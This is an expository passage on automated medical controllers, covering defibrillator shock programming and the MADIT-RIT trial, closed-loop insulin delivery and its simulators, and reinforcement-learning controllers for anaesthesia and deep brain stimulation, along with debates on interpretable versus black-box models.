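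Doctors call a shock inappropriate if it was not a response to a ventricular arrhythmia that met the programmed criteria. The most common cause is a fast rhythm that starts in the atria, as *Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* reports. Other causes include broken wires and electrical signals that the device mistakes for extra beats.

Inappropriate treatment has become less common but is still far from rare. *Device-related events do not alter long-term psychological distress after implantable cardioverter-defibrillator implantation* found inappropriate pacing or shocks in 8 per cent of patients over 24 months, and gives the usual rate with modern settings as under 10 per cent a year. Some newer devices keep the wire outside the heart and veins. For one of these, *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through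 1 Year* reports inappropriate shocks in 7.1 per cent of patients in the first year, higher than is typical with a wire through the veins. The problem is more common in children, and *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children*, a 14-year study, found that 22 per cent were affected.

### Three settings compared

Doctors used to set defibrillators to react quickly and at fairly low heart rates. According to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*, they believed this was necessary to prevent sudden death and accepted that it would cause more inappropriate shocks. Their reasoning was sensible, since ventricular fibrillation kills within minutes.

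The MADIT-RIT trial tested that belief in 1,500 patients who were at high risk but had never had a dangerous ventricular rhythm. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three settings, and an independent panel judged whether each treatment was appropriate. The table draws on the American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012), and the numbers of deaths were calculated from its percentages.

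| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| Wait at 170 to 199 beats a minute | 2.5 s | no treatment | 60 s |
| Wait at 200 to 249 | 1 s | 2.5 s | 12 s |
| Wait at 250 or more | 1 s | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| First inappropriate treatment | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| First appropriate treatment | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Deaths | 34 (6.6%) | 16 (3.2%) | 21 (4.3%) |

The high-rate setting prevented about one death for every 29 patients, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because few patients died. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction in the death rate runs from 15 to 76 per cent, and the interval for the delayed setting just includes no reduction. The trial's main purpose was to count inappropriate treatments, and the 2012 summary calls the results "hypothesis generating". Fainting did not increase significantly, but the trial was too small to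 rule out a substantial increase.

The fall in appropriate treatment is the more surprising result. Under the conventional setting, the device correctly identified and treated many ventricular tachycardias, most of which would apparently have stopped without treatment. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, an article on wearable defibrillators, notes that ending an arrhythmia does not prove that the patient would otherwise have died. Each of these treatments could have passed a review of the recording, because the tachycardia was real and the device followed its settings.

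Nobody knows for certain why fewer patients died. The American College of Cardiology's *Review of Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality with ICD Programming (MADIT-RIT)* (2014) suggests that needless pacing may do more harm than doctors had thought. Inappropriate pacing fell from 104 cases to 20 and 25 in the other two groups, while inappropriate shocks fell from 31 to 14 and 15. Shocks can damage heart muscle, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the illness that triggers them. *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* describes a study in which patients who had several shocks because of atrial fibrillation did worse, but those shocked because of a faulty wire did not, which suggests that shocks alone were not to blame.

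Anyone could read the old settings, and cardiologists could give a good reason for them, but it took a randomised trial to show that they probably caused deaths. Someone who reads the rule can tell what the device will do at 180 beats a minute, but not whether that will leave the patient better off. The readable rule did let researchers change a few numbers while leaving the rest of the device alone, and doctors could then apply the result by typing in the new numbers.

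### New settings and old devices

In *AHA*, a news report on the trial, Stuart quotes the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff's advice to favour "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy." Wilkoff accepted that devices would then miss some important arrhythmias. Boston Scientific, which makes defibrillators, funded the trial but had no obvious interest in one setting over another.

Later evidence supported longer waits. In a trial of 1,902 patients that AbuBaha and colleagues cite, devices that required 30 of 40 intervals to be short gave 5.1 inappropriate shocks per 100 patient-years, compared with 11.6 for devices that required 18 of 24. Fainting and deaths did not increase. Medical societies revised their advice, and *Association of Guideline-Based Medical Therapy with Malignant Arrhythmias and Mortality* lists settings based on it. The fibrillation zone starts at 200 to 220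 beats a minute and requires 24 to 30 beats, and a second zone starts at 185 and requires 30 beats or 12 seconds. Inappropriate shocks in the children's study also fell sharply after doctors raised the thresholds and lengthened detection in 2013 and 2014. But many patients received their devices before these trials, and those devices keep their old settings until someone changes them.

Manufacturers have also added rules for particular errors. The maker of the device with its wire outside the veins added one to recognise atrial signals that the device was counting as ventricular beats. Simulation on recordings from an earlier trial predicted 29 per cent fewer inappropriate shocks, and the first-year rate fell by 28 per cent, from 9.8 to 7.1 per cent of patients. But shocks caused by atrial signals fell only from 3.4 to 2.8 per cent. That accounts for less than a quarter of the improvement,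 so most of it probably came from something else, such as better surgical technique or choice of patients.

### Reading the recording afterwards

The defibrillator stores the electrical signal from before and during each episode, along with how it classified each beat. HMP Global Learning Network's *How to Troubleshoot ICD Problems* explains how a specialist can line up the beats the device counted with the stored signal. If some of the counted beats coincide with atrial activity or with the heart's electrical recovery after a beat, the device wrongly counted those signals as ventricular beats.

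This explanation is faithful because the specialist can apply the written rule to the recorded intervals and reach the same decision to shock. Although it comes too late to prevent that shock, it points to a remedy, such as a new threshold or a replacement wire, that can prevent another.

Remote monitoring can bring the recording to a clinic without a visit, which helps because patients often miss appointments. Patients missed them in the study that lists the newer settings, where clinics scheduled appointments every six months after the first two visits. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* points out that remote monitoring can also burden clinicians with false or unimportant alerts.

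### Machine learning around the device

Much current machine learning research on defibrillators concerns what happens before or after the shock decision. In *A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification*, van Krimpen, John and colleagues (2026) trained a network to sort episodes of fast atrial rhythm recorded by remotely monitored pacemakers and defibrillators. *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning* addresses who should get a defibrillator. Two-thirds of defibrillators implanted because of a weak heartbeat, the usual criterion, never deliver a life-saving shock.

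AbuBaha and colleagues report that neural networks can already match cardiologists at identifying rhythms from a single-lead recording. But most medical systems of this kind only give alerts or risk scores, and researchers have tested most of them only on past recordings. AbuBaha and colleagues discuss using reinforcement learning to adapt pacing and shocks to each patient, with a reward for a stable rhythm and a penalty for needless treatment, but the evidence they cite for such controllers in the heart comes from computer models. They propose adding a runtime monitor, built from fixed rules or a model of the heart, to enforce approved limits.

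Such a monitor would stop a policy from pacing at an absurd rate, but it might still allow a shock for the wrong rhythm if the shock was within its limits. Those limits must also be well chosen. A monitor enforcing the conventional settings from MADIT-RIT would have allowed the treatments that the trial found unnecessary.

Engineers can test a learned detector on stored recordings before it controls anything. Suppose the detector would spare 3 in 100 patients an inappropriate shock each year but miss 1 in 200 lethal episodes, and that 5 in 100 patients have a lethal episode each year. Over 4,000 patient-years, it would prevent 120 inappropriate shocks and miss one of 200 lethal episodes. By the 3/n rule used for Waymo's fleet, engineers would need to test it on about 600 recordings of lethal episodes without a miss to show that it misses fewer than 1 in 200. Even then, they could not learn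 from recordings how patients would have fared under different treatment, so the detector would still need a trial like MADIT-RIT.

### Reliability against readability

If a learned detector passed such a trial, doctors would have to decide whether to use a device that nobody could explain. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that proven reliability can be enough. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still do not fully understand lithium's effect on mood. They have also harmed patients by relying on plausible theories. Surgeons long removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they believed this would prevent the disease from returning, until trials showed otherwise. London concludes that regulators should approve a tool for specific uses in which it has proved accurate, compare it with existing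 care in trials, and keep checking it afterwards. He argues that patients can die if doctors choose a less accurate tool because it is easier to understand.

MADIT-RIT fits this argument well, since its measured result contradicted a readable rule and a convincing theory. But unlike a pill, which is the same in every hospital, a network may become less accurate when the equipment changes. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which revealed the type of machine and not the patient's condition. A test in the original hospital could have missed this.

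Rudin, a computer scientist, denies that accuracy usually requires a model nobody can read. In her work on failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms performed within 1 per cent of each other on the same data, and readable models led to larger gains because they exposed errors in the data. She also cites a commercial tool for predicting rearrest that uses more than 130 factors but does no better than three short rules based on age, sex and earlier offences. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well.

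Rudin and London disagree less than they seem to. Rudin's ban would allow a black box that clearly outperformed every readable alternative, and London's argument gives no reason to prefer a black box that only matches a readable rule. They differ mainly on how often a black box performs better. Rudin's evidence is strongest for data with a few meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests. A heart signal is a raw waveform, but engineers have already extracted useful features from it, including interval, regularity and shape. Anyone proposing a learned detector should therefore have to compare it with the best readable rule and the newest settings, since beating the conventional settings of 2012 would prove little.

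They also differ on what reading a model can reveal. One network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals had given those with asthma intensive care. London replies that the prediction was correct for patients receiving the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs that care. He is right that testing the model for its intended use should catch the problem, but someone has to think of the test. If the model is readable, a doctor might notice that it treats asthma as lowering the risk of death, even without looking for that problem.

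A third option is to keep the black box and add an explanation of each decision. Heat maps, which the tests on driving networks called into question, are a common example. Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that doctors should not rely on such explanations. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* takes up their argument and concludes that current methods cannot give the reasons behind a prediction for an individual patient. Rudin adds that if an explanation matched the model perfectly, it could replace the model.

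*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) replies that an imperfect explanation can still be useful. In one study it cites, radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when a heat map accompanied the AI's answer, partly because they were better at rejecting wrong answers. The paper adds that human experts' explanations often fail to describe how the experts reached their judgements.

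That defence works for a radiologist, who can look at the image again before deciding. Nobody reviews a defibrillator's decision before it delivers a shock, so an explanation is useful mainly to the specialist who must prevent another shock, and it needs to be faithful to how the device decided. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the wider debate, finds the case against black boxes compelling when they act autonomously, but not for all medical AI. That seems like the right starting point for defibrillators, but too strict as a permanent rule. If a learned detector reduced deaths in a large randomised trial against the best current settings, refusing it because nobody could read it would repeat the old mistake of trusting a plausible explanation over a measured result.

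## Automated insulin delivery while the patient sleeps

An insulin pump has minutes to act, while a defibrillator has seconds, but the pump acts hundreds of times a day, including all night. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood. Without enough insulin, their glucose rises, and acids called ketones can build up dangerously within hours. Too much insulin lowers glucose too far, which can cause a seizure and sometimes death. Doctors usually aim to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and they call the share of time a patient spends within those limits the time in range.

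Messori, Cobelli and Magni's *Artificial Pancreas* describes the parts of a closed-loop system: a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump, and a device that runs the control algorithm. Users of most current products still have to enter their meals, because food raises glucose faster than insulin infused under the skin can lower it. A fully automatic system has to respond to meals using only the glucose readings.

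### Dosing against two delays

The sensor sends a reading about every five minutes. It measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags behind glucose in the blood. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, model the lag like this:

rate of change of sensor glucose = (blood glucose − sensor glucose) ÷ lag time

When blood glucose falls steadily, the sensor reading is too high by the rate of fall times the lag. With a lag of 10 minutes and a fall of 2 mg/dL a minute, blood glucose is already 65 mg/dL when the sensor reads 85.

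Insulin adds a longer delay, since a dose under the skin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect. The pump also cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. If it stops when glucose is already low, earlier doses keep lowering glucose, so a controller has to act on predicted glucose levels.

One common method is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which engineers also use widely in factories:

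insulin rate = usual rate + a × distance above target + b × accumulated distance + c × rate of rise

Engineers tune the numbers a, b and c. If glucose is high but falling fast, the last term can cancel the first. The clinical trials of PID control for diabetes took place in the 2000s, according to *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Event-Triggered Control* (Ikemoto, Maruyama and Hashimoto, 2026). Model predictive control has since become widespread. It uses a model of the patient to forecast glucose, then picks the doses that should bring the forecast closest to the target.

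Suppose a sleeping adult who uses 34 units of insulin a day has a reading of 160 mg/dL at 3 a.m., and the target is 120. By a clinical rule of thumb, one unit lowers glucose by 1,700 divided by the daily dose, here 50 mg/dL. The controller estimates that insulin from earlier doses will lower glucose by 45 over the next two hours and that the liver will raise it by 70:

forecast = 160 − 45 + 70 = 185 mg/dL

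insulin needed = (185 − 120) ÷ 50 = 1.3 units

Two hours contain 24 five-minute steps, so the pump gives 1.3 ÷ 24 = 0.054 units now. Five minutes later, the controller discards the rest of the plan and calculates again. If the new reading is 150, the dose drops to about 0.046 units. If it is 90, the forecast is 115, which is below the target, so the pump gives nothing. Real controllers also model how slowly each dose takes effect and compare many possible sequences of doses.

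As with the defibrillator's rule, a faithful explanation of each dose is easy to produce from the pump's records.

### Ninety-six decisions a night

A person has enough time to review any one of the pump's 288 daily decisions, but 96 of them fall within eight hours of sleep. Reviewing all 288 for half a minute each would take 2.4 hours a day.

Reviewing the doses one by one would also achieve little. The dose in the example lowers glucose by less than 3 mg/dL, too little for anyone to object to. Twenty such doses in a row total more than a unit and lower glucose by 54 mg/dL. The harm would come from the run of doses, so a reviewer has to judge the rule that produces them.

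Manufacturers therefore rely on safeguards that work without a reviewer. The simplest is a dose limit, but limiting only the delivery rate can allow too much insulin. Ikemoto and colleagues cap their simulated pump at 0.15 units a minute, or 9 units an hour. An hour at that rate would be enough to lower glucose by 450 mg/dL for the adult in the example. A useful limit also has to account for insulin still active in the body.

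A second safeguard stops the insulin when the system forecasts low blood sugar. This works without anyone awake, but it cannot undo doses already given, so the system also sounds an alarm to get the user to eat sugar. If the glucose readings stop arriving, the pump goes back to the hourly doses a doctor chose in advance.

Alarms bring back the need for a person to act, which automation was meant to remove. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) describes a recall of certain Tandem Mobi pumps that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced in November 2026. The pumps could falsely detect a blockage in the insulin flow and then stop the insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted treatment. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October.

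It makes sense for the pump to stop when a blockage is real, since the user has to clear it. When the alarm is false, the stop itself cuts off the insulin, and a user who sleeps through the alarm may go without it for hours. Restarting automatically after a short test would reduce that risk, but a pump with a real blockage would then need another way to alert the user.

### Virtual patients in place of animals

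Engineers can test a controller and its safeguards on simulated patients before any person uses them. In January 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal trials of closed-loop insulin control. In April it allowed a human trial "solely on the basis of" simulated tests (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009, *In Silico Preclinical Trials*). Researchers in Virginia began treating patients in late June and had tested the system on five by October (University of Virginia, 2008).

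Kovatchev and colleagues argued that large simulations would cover the differences between patients better than small animal trials. Their simulator has 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Equations track glucose from the stomach through the gut into the blood and tissues, and insulin from the skin to the blood and liver. Each virtual patient has its own values in these equations, such as how strongly insulin acts on the liver. The adults' daily insulin needs range from 21 to 98 units, so a controller that suits only the average patient should fail visibly. Other equations simulate the errors and delays of real sensors and pumps, respectively.

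Simulation is also fast. *Diabetes Technology*, a review of the field, reports that simulating a day takes under two seconds, so a year for one patient takes about 12 minutes. Engineers can use that speed to simulate rare faults. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* gives the examples of lost sensor data, large calibration errors, failed communication and meals that the user forgot to enter.

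But the first virtual patients were partly guesswork. Dalla Man and colleagues explain that reliable data on how the model's parameters vary together existed only for adults without diabetes. The designers kept that variation and changed some of the averages, for example by making children more sensitive to insulin. The 2013 version added checks to reject implausible patients, such as any whose glucose would settle below 300 mg/dL without insulin.

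The 2008 version also made controllers look safer than they were. In later closed-loop trials, real patients had low glucose much more often than virtual ones, according to *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014). Both early versions left out the daily rhythm of insulin's effect, so the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and dinner, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*. They also left out the rise in glucose that many patients have before waking, which matters for a device that works overnight. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018) added both in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* and extended the simulator's valid range from a single meal to a single day. Exercise remained a gap, according to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes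 patients*.

Kovatchev and colleagues had warned from the start that simulation was "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials." It is best at eliminating bad controllers, because one that fails on virtual patients is probably unsafe. Success is weaker evidence of safety, since the simulation leaves out some of the hardest nights.

### What a randomised trial found

Sue Brown and colleagues published a pivotal trial, the kind that supports a product's approval, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019. They randomly assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 14 to 71, to six months with either a closed-loop system or a sensor and pump without closed-loop control.

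| | Closed loop | Sensor and pump |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 112 | 56 |
| Time in range before the trial | 61% | 59% |
| Time in range during the trial | 71% | 59% |
| Episodes of severe low glucose | 0 | 0 |
| Episodes of ketoacidosis | 1 | 0 |

After adjustment, the difference in time in range was 11 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 14), or about 2.6 hours a day. Time below 70 mg/dL fell slightly, so the gain did not come with more low readings.

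The trial provides much less evidence about rare disasters. The closed-loop group had no severe episodes in about 56 patient-years. By the 3/n rule used for Waymo's fleet, that rules out only rates above about 5 per 100 patient-years. The patients also entered their meals, so the result does not apply to a fully automatic system.

### A learned controller that waits

Reinforcement learning might produce such a system, because a network can learn a response to meals that engineers would struggle to write down. Ikemoto and colleagues built one that received only the current glucose reading and the previous insulin rate, with no information about meals. They trained it in simulation, separately on each of ten virtual adults, for up to 2,000 two-day runs. That is as much as 11 years of trial and error per patient, which nobody could attempt on a real person.

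Their design is event-triggered, so the controller changes the dose only after glucose has moved by a certain amount, which the network chose each time from between 15 and 25 mg/dL. The design aims to save battery power by sending fewer wireless messages. The table compares it with a well-tuned PID controller and with a learned controller that could change the dose at every reading, which in this simulation came every three minutes. The averages and daily counts are calculated from the study's results for each patient.

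| Controller | Virtual adults controlled | Average time in range | Dose updates a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 10 of 10 | 69% | 480 |
| Learned, event-triggered | 10 of 10 | 71% | about 22 |
| Learned, every reading | 1 of 10 | not given | 480 |

"Controlled" is a lenient standard here. It means that runs lasted, on average, at least 90 per cent of the two days before glucose first fell below 10 mg/dL or rose above 600. A real patient would be in mortal danger long before reaching either limit. Most of the two-point advantage over PID came from one virtual adult, and five of the ten virtual adults stayed below the usual clinical goal of 70 per cent time in range.

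The fall from 480 updates to 22 is more impressive, and it also made learning easier. At the lower rate there would be about seven updates in a night, although a sleeping patient can't review those either. Ikemoto and colleagues say that the trigger makes the controller easier to interpret. This is true of the timing, since anyone can see that glucose moved by 20 mg/dL, but a network still determines the size of the new dose.

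A small test can miss a problem that affects only some patients. With the trigger fixed at 15 mg/dL, nine of the ten virtual adults completed every run, but the tenth got through only 55 per cent of the two days on average.

These results also come from using the simulator beyond what the FDA accepted. Ikemoto and colleagues described the 2008 model and ran it for two days with up to six meals a day. Dalla Man and colleagues say that the FDA had accepted the 2008 and 2013 versions for a single meal only, and that results for several meals "would not be realistic" because the simulated patients' responses never change.

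### Rewards and time steps

Ikemoto's comparison with the every-reading controller gave a reward of 1 point for a reading in range and 0 otherwise. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) used a graded reward, and the second column of figures comes from that formula.

| Glucose (mg/dL) | In-range reward | Graded reward |
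|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | −19 |
| 70 | 1 | about 0 |
| 112 | 1 | +51 |
| 180 | 1 | about 0 |
| 300 | 0 | −17 |

The in-range reward is the same for a glucose level of 65 as for 40, although 40 is an emergency. The graded reward differs between the two, but it penalises 40 and 300 almost equally, even though a few hours at 300 are usually far less dangerous than a few hours at 40. Frost and colleagues add a penalty of 10,000 when glucose leaves the range of 10 to 600. A company that wanted to use such a controller overnight would need to defend these numbers to doctors, because the numbers determine which risks the policy accepts.

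Frost and colleagues studied a different source of error, the timing of the training data. Researchers usually cannot let a policy experiment on patients, so they train it on hospital records, a method called offline reinforcement learning. Nurses measure glucose and change insulin at irregular times, and researchers often average the records into equal blocks of up to four hours. If a patient spends half an hour of a four-hour block at 50 mg/dL and the rest at 150, the recorded average is 138, which doesn't show the emergency.

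Averaging can also make cause and effect appear reversed. In records from 12,238 intensive-care patients, staff who raised insulin after a high reading typically did so within 14 minutes, so both events usually fell in the same block. The recommended way of preparing the data pairs each dose with the glucose from the block before, so the high reading that prompted the extra insulin looks like its result. Even with one-hour blocks, this happened to more than 70 per cent of the pairs of high readings and insulin increases.

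Frost and colleagues measured the damage in a trial on virtual patients. In place of a competent clinician, they used a partly trained network that changed doses at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. They then trained three learning methods on its records, some with the original timing and some grouped into blocks, and tested the resulting policies on virtual patients they had held back from training.

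Every policy trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the stand-in clinician, and some did up to 60 per cent worse than policies trained on the original timing. The standard way to check a policy without trying it is to estimate its performance from the same records. For policies trained on blocks, these estimates were 1.5 to 3 times better than the actual results. With the original timing, the estimates were fairly accurate for the two methods that try to improve on the records.

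This fault would affect a home pump less than a hospital system, because the pump gets its readings at regular intervals. The random intervals were also more erratic than those in real care. But the false reassurance is a serious problem for the field, because 43 of the 50 medical studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed had changed the timing of their data in a similar way, and 45 had tested their policies only on past records. In *Insulin4RL*, Frost and Harris (2026) have since released 376,310 insulin decisions from intensive care with the original timing, so other researchers can avoid the fault.

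Only three of the 50 studies had tested a policy on people, and one of those policies controlled insulin doses. Guangyu Wang and colleagues tested that policy in 2023 on 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, whose average glucose fell from about 200 to 155 mg/dL. The result is encouraging, but most people with type 2 diabetes still make some insulin, and hospital staff are on hand if a dose is wrong. None of the 50 studies had tested a learned policy on people with type 1 diabetes, let alone overnight at home. The review covered only policies trained on past data, so other kinds of policy may have been tested on people.

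Some researchers constrain a learned policy with a fixed limit. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* combines reinforcement learning with model predictive control and reports tests on 20 virtual patients. The limiter is a runtime monitor like those in driverless cars, and it depends on the same glucose sensor as the policy.

### A correct explanation of a false reading

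In November 2025, Abbott warned users that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors gave falsely low glucose readings. The warning covered about 3 million sensors in the United States, and Abbott traced the fault to one production line, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries*. By 14 November, Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths, according to an alert reproduced in the Alabama Board of Medical Examiners' *FDA ALERT*. When the first alert appeared, all seven deaths had occurred outside the United States. By 7 January 2026, the FDA listed 860 serious injuries and still seven deaths. The agency classified the recall as Class I, its most serious category, according to the American Hospital Association's *FDA issues most serious recall for certain glucose monitor sensors*.

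The FDA warns that a patient who trusts a false low reading may eat sugar they do not need, or skip or delay insulin. A closed-loop pump that received the same reading would withhold the insulin by itself.

Suppose a patient's glucose is 220 mg/dL at 3 a.m. but the sensor reports 65. The controller stops the insulin and logs the reason as "glucose 65, forecast low." That explanation is faithful, since an engineer who replays the recorded readings will get the same decision, and one who raises the reading will see the insulin resume. The explanation passes both tests, even though the patient's glucose keeps rising. The fallback to preset doses does not start because the sensor is still sending plausible numbers.

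Finding the error requires information from outside the loop, such as a finger-prick blood test. The pump can make a weaker check by comparing the readings with its own forecasts. A person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin should see their glucose climb within hours, so if the reading is still 65 after three hours, the sensor may be wrong. But exercise the evening before could also keep glucose low, so the pump should not resume dosing on this evidence alone. It would have to wake the patient and ask for a blood test.

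Measuring ketones as well as glucose could help to show whether a low glucose reading is correct. In August 2026 the FDA authorised Abbott's Libre Duo, the first wearable device to monitor both continuously (FDA, 2026). Rising ketones would be a reason to doubt a low glucose reading, although going without food can also raise them. Since both measurements come from one device, a manufacturing fault might distort both.

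## Learned controllers for anaesthesia and brain stimulation tried on people

Most medical controllers trained by reinforcement learning have treated only simulated patients. Two exceptions acted on the human brain. One gave an anaesthetic to healthy volunteers in a 2014 study, and the other adjusted electrical stimulation for people with Parkinson's disease in a 2023 study. Both were research systems, and the adaptive brain stimulator that American doctors can now prescribe follows a much simpler rule.

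### Propofol for 15 volunteers

Propofol is an anaesthetic that doctors infuse into a vein. Too little may leave a patient aware during surgery, and too much depresses breathing and blood pressure. In *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014) let a learned controller set the dose using the bispectral index (BIS), which a commercial monitor calculates from electrical activity at the scalp. A BIS of 100 means normal wakefulness, and 0 means no detectable brain activity.

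Every five seconds, the controller calculated how far the BIS was from its target and how fast that gap was changing. It then chose one of 15 infusion rates, from 0 to 6 millilitres a minute. The reward had a single term:

reward = −|BIS − target|

The penalty was the same for a BIS 10 points too high as for one 10 points too low, and it did not depend on blood pressure, breathing or the amount of drug. As with insulin, the pump could not remove the drug, so the policy had to learn to stop early. In an earlier study, a dose took an average of 2.7 minutes to reach its full effect on the BIS.

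The researchers trained the policy on one kind of simulated patient, a 21-year-old man weighing 75 kilograms, and varied how quickly the drug reached his brain. Training took a week on a desktop computer and covered 50 million runs, or about 7,900 years of simulated anaesthesia. They then tested the policy on a more varied set of 1,000 virtual patients, with simulated surgical pain and sensor noise.

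The finished policy was a lookup table with a million entries, but the dose depended on only two numbers, the gap and its rate of change. An engineer could therefore chart the whole policy, with an infusion rate for every combination of the two. The chart would be a faithful global explanation of what the controller does, but it would not show why one rate had earned more reward than another.

The 15 volunteers were 18 to 26 years old, and 11 were men. The researchers held each of them at BIS targets of 40 and 60, in random order, and applied an electrical stimulus to the thigh to imitate surgery. The goal was to stay within five points of the target for 80 per cent of the time. At 60, the average was 84 per cent, and 10 volunteers met the goal. At 40, the deeper level, the average was 64 per cent, and two volunteers met it. Moore and colleagues call this a narrow miss, which seems generous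 for an average 16 percentage points below the goal. In earlier tests on virtual patients, the median was 82 per cent.

One volunteer had a cold and coughed so much that the BIS stayed near 40 for only 28 per cent of the time. Another session was cut short because someone set the pump wrongly after changing a syringe. The study showed that the controller could keep young, healthy people anaesthetised for about an hour, but it included no surgery and no comparison group, so it did not show that the controller did this better than an anaesthetist.

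Learned controllers have made little visible progress towards the operating theatre since then. *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning* lists three newer ones, published between 2023 and 2025, all tested in simulation. Other closed-loop systems have reached randomised trials in surgical patients. *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration* (Hureau, Caillau and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of expert-system software that adjusted the dose of a painkiller for 52 adults having burn surgery. *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children* describes a multi-hospital randomised trial that used the same brain index as the 2014 study.

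### Stimulation for four people with Parkinson's disease

In deep brain stimulation, a generator in the chest sends electrical pulses through electrodes to brain regions that control movement. This reduces tremor and slowness, but too much stimulation can impair speech or cause involuntary movements. In *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a controller to adjust the strength of the pulses.

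The electrodes also measured beta activity, brain waves of 13 to 35 cycles a second that Parkinson's disease tends to strengthen. Every two seconds, the controller received the last ten beta readings and chose a strength between zero and the level that doctors had already set for that person's continuous stimulation. It could never exceed that level. The reward was

reward = −(1 if beta is above a threshold, otherwise 0) − 0.3 × share of the usual strength

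The reward subtracted 0.3 points for full stimulation and 1 point for a high beta reading. If later effects are ignored, full stimulation had a higher expected reward than none only if it lowered the chance of a high reading by more than 30 percentage points. The researchers left tremor, slowness and the patient's own opinion out of the reward because they assessed these only once per session. A policy could therefore score well while symptoms returned, which was a risk for two participants whose tremor came back within seconds when stimulation was weak.

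Running 50 million trials on a patient is impossible, so the researchers began with a controller that chose stimulation strengths at random above a safe minimum. Between monthly visits, they trained new policies on each person's recordings, including those from sessions with earlier learned policies. They also trained a model to simulate that person's responses and used it to estimate, before the next visit, which policies would do best. This approach generally ranked policies more accurately than two existing methods.

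The policy was a neural network that needed about 120,000 multiplications per decision. The researchers trained a smaller network to copy it, which cut this to about 410. Even the smaller network ran on a tablet that communicated with the implant by Bluetooth. It would be easier to fit into an implant, but a doctor still could not tell from its 410 weights why the stimulation strength had changed.

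Four people with Parkinson's disease received about 15 hours of learned control in total, in sessions of 5 to 20 minutes, with clinical experts supervising closely. The learned controllers used 20 to 55 per cent less stimulation energy than continuous stimulation. Most comparisons of beta activity, hand speed, tremor and patient ratings showed no statistically significant difference. Gao and colleagues conclude that the treatment was no less effective, but with so few people and sessions, the study could easily have missed a real loss of effectiveness. A trial designed to rule out such a loss would set the largest acceptable loss in advance and test whether the true loss was smaller.

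### The threshold rule in the approved device

When Gao and colleagues wrote, the deep brain stimulators approved in the United States delivered pulses of fixed strength. In February 2025 the FDA approved an adaptive version from Medtronic, which had also supplied the research device. It responds to a similar brain signal, but with one or two thresholds instead of a learned policy. With one threshold, stimulation rises when the signal is above it and falls when the signal is below. The two-threshold rule works more gradually:

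| Brain signal | Stimulation |
|---|---|
| above the upper threshold | rises slowly |
| between the thresholds | stays the same |
| below the lower threshold | falls slowly |

Doctors choose the thresholds and the highest and lowest stimulation strengths. As with the defibrillator's rule, anyone with the settings and the recorded signal can work out why the device acted. Gao and colleagues object that finding good thresholds takes a lot of trial and error for each patient, and that settings chosen in the clinic may not suit a day with more exercise or a late dose of medicine.

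The ADAPT-PD trial supported the approval. Its participants were already doing well on continuous stimulation, and they recorded in diaries how long they could move well without troublesome involuntary movements. For most, this time was about the same with adaptive stimulation as before. They used adaptive stimulation in daily life, a far more demanding test than 20 minutes in a clinic. But the trial did not randomly assign people to adaptive or continuous stimulation, so it is better evidence that patients tolerate the threshold rule than that they benefit from it.

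### Supervision and a false reading

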